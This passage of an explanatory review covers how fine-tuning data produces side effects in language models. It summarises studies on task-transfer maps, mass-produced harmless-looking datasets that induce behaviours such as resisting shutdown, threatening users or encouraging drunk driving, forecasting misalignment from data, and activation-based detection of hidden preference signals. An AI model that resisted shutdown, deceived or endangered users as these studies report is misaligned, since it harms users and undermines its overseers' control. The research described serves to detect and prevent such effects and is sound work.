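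Mixing in unrelated chat data had less effect on models trained on harmful advice. When Minder and colleagues did this, the traces of the harmful training became weaker but did not disappear, and the models were still misaligned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing datasets. In their number experiment, removing the names that distinguished the poisoned lists stopped the German answers, but they haven't tested the idea on ordinary training data. Standardising would also be hard when the distinguishing feature is the subject itself, as with the fish recipes.

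## Predicting what an added dataset will do

Most of the side effects described so far were found only after a model had been trained. Researchers have since tried to predict what a dataset will do before training on it. They have predicted accuracy on a target task fairly well, but only after a couple of dozen trial runs. Changes in general behaviour are harder to predict because the developer may not know which behaviour to look for.

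### A map of which tasks help which

In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) measured how eight kinds of training task affect one another. They took 110 papers on motor control and its disorders and had a language model turn passages into definitions, causal explanations, fill-in-the-blank items, term matching, two kinds of multiple-choice question, critiques of methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence. Because all the tasks came from the same papers, they differed much more in type than in subject matter.

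Each training run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen tasks. The target task was never one of them, so the model's accuracy on it depended on what the model had learned from the other tasks. The study included 751 fine-tuning runs on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

Siboni and Rostami then fitted a simple additive model for each target:

accuracy on target = μ + sum over tasks S of β(S) × z(S)

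Here z(S) is 1 if task S is in the mixture and 0 if it isn't, μ is a constant, and β(S) is the change in accuracy from adding S while the total number of examples stays the same. The transfer map is the full set of these effects, for every task on every target. The effects are signed, because a task can raise or lower accuracy, and directed, because the effect of A on B can differ from the effect of B on A.

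The table shows the effects on Qwen3-32B's multi-hop accuracy, in percentage points. Adding a task changed accuracy by −0.17 points on average, so the two columns differ by 0.17.

| Task | Effect compared with an average task | Effect of adding it (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.27 | +5.10 |
| Causal explanations | +2.55 | +2.38 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | +1.27 | +1.10 |
| Term matching | +0.75 | +0.58 |
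| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Critiques of methods | −9.72 | −9.89 |

To choose a mixture, the developer keeps the four tasks with a positive β and drops the other three. The predicted gain over training on all seven is 0.20 + 0.26 + 9.89 = 10.35 points. Before the test, Siboni and Rostami had recorded a prediction of 9.9 points, using a slightly different fit that counted repeated runs separately. The measured gain was 11.9 points, with a 95% interval of 7.0 to 16.8.

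The average error across eight recorded predictions of this kind was 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. In two of the eight tests, both on causal explanations, the map predicted a small gain but accuracy fell by about one point, which could be due to chance.

### One task that undoes the rest

Training Qwen3-32B on all seven other tasks raised its multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%. Training without the three dropped tasks raised it to 34%, and according to the table above, critiques account for nearly all of the difference. When critiques were the target, training on all the other tasks raised accuracy from 7% to 8%, and training on the selected mixture raised it to 16%. Multi-hop questions did the most harm to critique accuracy, so the two tasks hurt each other.

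In other pairs, the effect depended on which task was added. Definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points compared with an average task. Adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points, or by 1.2 points compared with an average task. Of the 28 pairs of tasks, three had clearly opposite effects in the two directions in Qwen3-32B, and four did in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

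The accuracy figures need some caution. A program counted an open answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer written by another language model. When Siboni and Rostami looked only at single-sentence answers, the two largest of the eight measured effects barely changed, but two others disappeared or reversed. Dropping a task also leaves room for more examples of the remaining tasks, and no run separated the benefit of those extra examples from the benefit of removing the harmful task.

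### More tasks, or more similar ones

Average accuracy on a new task can rise with the number of training tasks even when some of those tasks lower it. Suppose three training tasks change accuracy by +6, +6 and −3 points, and their effects add. Averaged over the possible choices of tasks, the gain is 3 points with one task, 6 with two and 9 with all three, but training on only the first two gains 12. Developers often cite such a rise as a reason to train on every task they can generate.

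No amount of data can separate a bonus for each additional task from the effects of the individual tasks, because the number of tasks in a mixture is the sum of the z(S). If the model includes such a bonus, a developer can raise it by one point, lower every β by one point and get exactly the same predictions. Saying that more tasks help is therefore the same as saying that the average task helps, which is not a reason to add every task.

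Qwen3-32B showed a pattern similar to the invented example. Average multi-hop accuracy rose from 24.7% with one training task to 32.1% with six, none of which was critiques. When critiques were added as the seventh task, accuracy fell to 22.0%. Across unseen mixtures, which tasks were present explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on a given target, while the number of tasks explained 11%.

Another common approach is to pick the tasks that most resemble the target. A similarity score is the same in both directions and has no sign, so it can't show that one task helps a second while the second hurts the first. Siboni and Rostami tested a selector that kept the tasks with text closest to the target's. On multi-hop questions and critiques, its mixtures scored 3 to 16 points below the map's, however many tasks it kept. When critiques were the target, it always chose multi-hop questions, the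 most harmful task available.

Similarity was a worse predictor here than in the mid-training experiments by Liu and colleagues, where it correlated with later improvement in small models. They compared whole corpora on different subjects, such as code and mathematics. Similarity may be good enough for predicting that code will help with code, and still be useless for choosing among tasks made from the same papers.

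Doing better than similarity may not require a full map. A simpler method is to train a model on each task alone, rank the tasks by how well those models do on the target, and keep the top few. The resulting mixture came within 2.7 points of the map's mixture on both neuroscience models. This method needs only seven runs, although the researchers used the map to decide how many tasks to keep. Training on only the best task did about as well on the target, but accuracy on the other tasks was on average 2.7 points lower than with the map's mixture. The map's mixture did 2.4 points worse on those tasks than training on everything.

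### Other models and another corpus

The map transferred well between models. Maps fitted to four smaller Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with the 32-billion-parameter model's map, and the Mistral map had a correlation of 0.88 with it. Mixtures chosen using the largest model's map beat training on all the data in 11 of 12 tests at the smaller sizes, by 4.4 points on average. Fitting a new map at each size raised the gain to 6.5 points.

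The map carried over poorly to a second corpus, 951 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. The correlations with the two neuroscience maps were 0.55 and 0.28, and a map fitted to the abstracts did not help in choosing among mixtures. Critiques were still the most harmful task for multi-hop questions. The second corpus also had shorter documents, far fewer training examples and a tenth as many test questions, and any of these could have made its map noisier. Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is a property of the data and not of the model. The evidence that models matter little is good, but the change of subject may not be the only reason the map changed.

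A developer with a new corpus should therefore fit a new map. In Qwen3-32B, 24 trial runs recovered 96% of the full set's benefit and took about 22 hours on one GPU.

The map is less useful for predicting the effect of adding a very small amount of data. Every task in these mixtures made up at least a seventh of the examples, and the formula includes only whether a task is present. It can't show whether a 1% share would be too small for the model to learn the task, or how harm grows with the share.

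It also doesn't account for task order. Siboni and Rostami predicted that a model would do better if the more helpful of two tasks came last. With definitions and critiques, this order improved scores on multi-hop questions by 8 to 10 points at three model sizes. But they had recorded the prediction for five pairs, and it held only for this one. For another pair, the effect was clearly reversed.

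### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with side effects

Side effects are harder to define in advance than accuracy because they can be almost anything. Until recently, researchers could also test prediction methods on only a few dozen known examples, such as the insecure code and the old bird names. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues automated the search for examples and produced 6,575 datasets that each cause one of eight behaviours. Most of the datasets contain about 150 questions and answers. The behaviours include encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, reacting to criticism with distress and recommending an academic career.

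A dataset had to do well on three criteria:

- **Elicitation:** a model fine-tuned on the data shows the behaviour more often than before.
- **Naturalness:** the data resemble ordinary post-training data.
- **Surprise:** a reader of the data would not expect the behaviour.

Language models judged all three. A long search for data that one judge finds natural and surprising will also turn up data that the judge rates that way by mistake. Ye and colleagues therefore worked in two stages. They first used several search methods and a cheap judge to produce 9,119 candidates. Stronger models that had played no part in the search then scored the candidates again, and 6,575 still raised the behaviour.

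One of the datasets consists of everyday questions, such as what to cook with a rotisserie chicken or how to explain carrying the one in addition. After training on it, a small model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home. But the effects are usually modest. On a scale from 0 to 1, this model's average score for encouraging drunk driving rose from about 0.10 before training to 0.22 after.

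The search used only a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also raised the behaviour in all five of the other models tested, the largest with 14 billion. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect the judges had predicted and 53% for those whose effect none of them had predicted. So surprising effects seem to depend more on the particular model, or to be weaker and easier to miss.

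### What the prediction scores measure

Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and say which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was right in 86%.

Random guessing does so well because most of the datasets cause several of the eight behaviours, and naming any of them counted as correct. Always answering "resisting shutdown" would have been correct for at least 67% of the datasets, a higher score than the researchers achieved. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from giving that answer. If only the behaviour that the search targeted counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Both scores are lower by that measure, but the model's lead over the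 researchers is larger.

About half of the study's datasets came from data evolution, a method that favoured data whose effects its judges could not predict. The scores therefore don't estimate how well anyone would predict the effects of an ordinary training set, where bad effects may be easier to foresee.

The choice of the study's 64 datasets matters even more. For each behaviour, Ye and colleagues grouped datasets by how many of three GPT-5.6 models had identified their effect (none, one, two or all three) and took two from each group. This fixes the three models' average accuracy at 50% on the intended behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three, so its 57% in new trials largely reflects this selection, and including more of the easy datasets would have raised that figure.

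The people's scores were not used in the selection. They did 24 percentage points better than chance on the datasets that all three models had identified, and only 5 points better on those that none had. These results suggest that the measure of surprise has some meaning, though the sample was small, with 168 answers from 21 people.

Selecting surprising datasets also favours those with wrong labels. If a dataset seems to cause a behaviour only because of chance in one training run, a sensible reader won't predict that behaviour, and the dataset will count as surprising. Ye and colleagues repeated the training on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, and only 66% met that version's standard again. Among the models' answers counted as naming the wrong behaviour, 28% named one that the dataset did cause.

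Some of the effects may not be specific to the chosen data. For some behaviours, models fine-tuned on random samples of ordinary post-training data also exceeded the original threshold, so the later version requires a dataset to score well above 40 models trained on such samples. The collection shows that harmless-looking data with side effects are easy to find by searching, but it does not measure how often a developer would add such data by accident.

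### Forecasting whether anything will go wrong

The readers in that study knew that every dataset had an effect and only had to identify it, but a developer first needs to know whether a dataset will have one. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested this kind of prediction with more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given failure, such as flattery or deception. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. Some datasets contained a deliberate but subtle flaw, some were harmless, and others mixed real post-training data with flawed examples, which made up 10% to 50% of the total.

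Frontier models did badly when they only read 100 examples and gave a probability. Given one case in which the failure increased and one in which it didn't, they gave the higher probability to the case with the increase between 48% and 65% of the time; guessing would get 50%. This is much worse than the 86% in the other study, but the question was harder and no popular answer was usually right. Only about 22% of the test cases showed an increase.

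Chen and colleagues raised the figure to 80% by combining four numbers:

1. how often the failure had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs on other data
2. how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, as scored by a language model that can search the whole dataset
3. the highest such score for any of the failures, as a measure of how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour
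4. how often the model already shows the failure before training

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, learned the weights from 12 weaker models and was tested on five stronger ones and new datasets. The broad measure mattered far more than the specific one. So the method is better at detecting a bad dataset than at predicting its specific effects, which is consistent with the insecure code experiments, where narrow flaws led to broad misbehaviour.

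The forecasts were less useful for cleaning data. Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations. Models trained on the rest usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, the same kind of test that had provided the labels for the forecasts. In longer automated conversations with GPT-4.1, misbehaviour rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

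The method also depends on a reader finding something wrong in the text, so it would probably do worse on datasets like those of Ye and colleagues, which were designed to look harmless.

### Looking for the effect inside the model

Reading the data can't reveal a signal that no reader would recognise. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, worked with text that shifts a model's preferences, for example towards pandas, although filters had removed everything related to pandas. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything in it. They used the untrained model itself as the detector:

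1. Run each training example through the model and record its activations at the last token.
2. Average these over all the examples.
3. Ask the model test questions, and add a multiple of the average to its activations while it answers.
4. Check whether the answers have changed.

The idea is that the average contains weak traces of whatever the examples have in common, and that adding the average has some of the same effect as training. The table shows the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

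| Item | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The Reagan prediction gets the direction right but is far too low, at 22% when the actual figure was 98%. The New York prediction gets the direction wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples of the average and reported the one that gave the best result, which a developer can't do before training the model. If the multiple is too large, the model produces nonsense.

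The method took between a tenth and about a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning. It requires access to the model's activations, so it doesn't work for models available only through an interface. Wang and colleagues didn't test it on mixtures, where averaging is likely to work badly. If only 1% of the examples carry a signal, the signal in the average is a hundredth as strong as it would be if all of them did. A developer who knows which data are new can average those alone, but that ignores how they interact with the rest.

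### Checks a developer could run today

Developers can use all of these methods now, though the resources they require vary widely. Developers can also check the probability the model assigns to unusual words in the new text, which predicted how far "vermilion" would spread.

| Check | What it requires | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Have a language model read the new data and list possible side effects | Very little computation | Effects that leave no visible sign in the text |
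| Look up the probabilities of unusual words | One pass through the new data | Effects that don't come from a surprising word |
| Forecast failures from earlier runs, like Chen and colleagues | Results from many past fine-tuning runs | Failures not on the list, and flaws that the reader overlooks |
| Add the average activation, like Wang and colleagues | Access to the model's activations | The size and sometimes the direction of an effect, and probably signals in a small part of the data |
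| Fit a transfer map, like Siboni and Rostami | About 24 trial runs | Side effects on behaviour, and effects of order or of very small shares |
| Train a trial model on the whole mixture | At least two fine-tuning runs | Any behaviour that the tests don't cover |

Trial training is the most dependable of these methods because it is the only one that tests the old and new data together. Clean examples can strengthen a behaviour that the new data would not cause alone, as with the German answers to Michael, and checking only the new data would not reveal this.

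The second run in the last row is a control, which uses the same mixture but with ordinary data in place of the addition. Almost any fine-tuning changes some behaviours, so the developer should compare the trial model with the control. Repeating both runs is better still, because about a third of the 540 datasets did not meet the standard a second time. The tests should include prompts that resemble the new data, where conditional misbehaviour is most likely to appear.

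A developer who can't do trial runs at full size can test the dataset on a smaller model. Most of the effects that Ye and colleagues found in a small model also appeared in larger ones. They didn't search for effects in the larger models, though, so it isn't known how many appear only in larger models.
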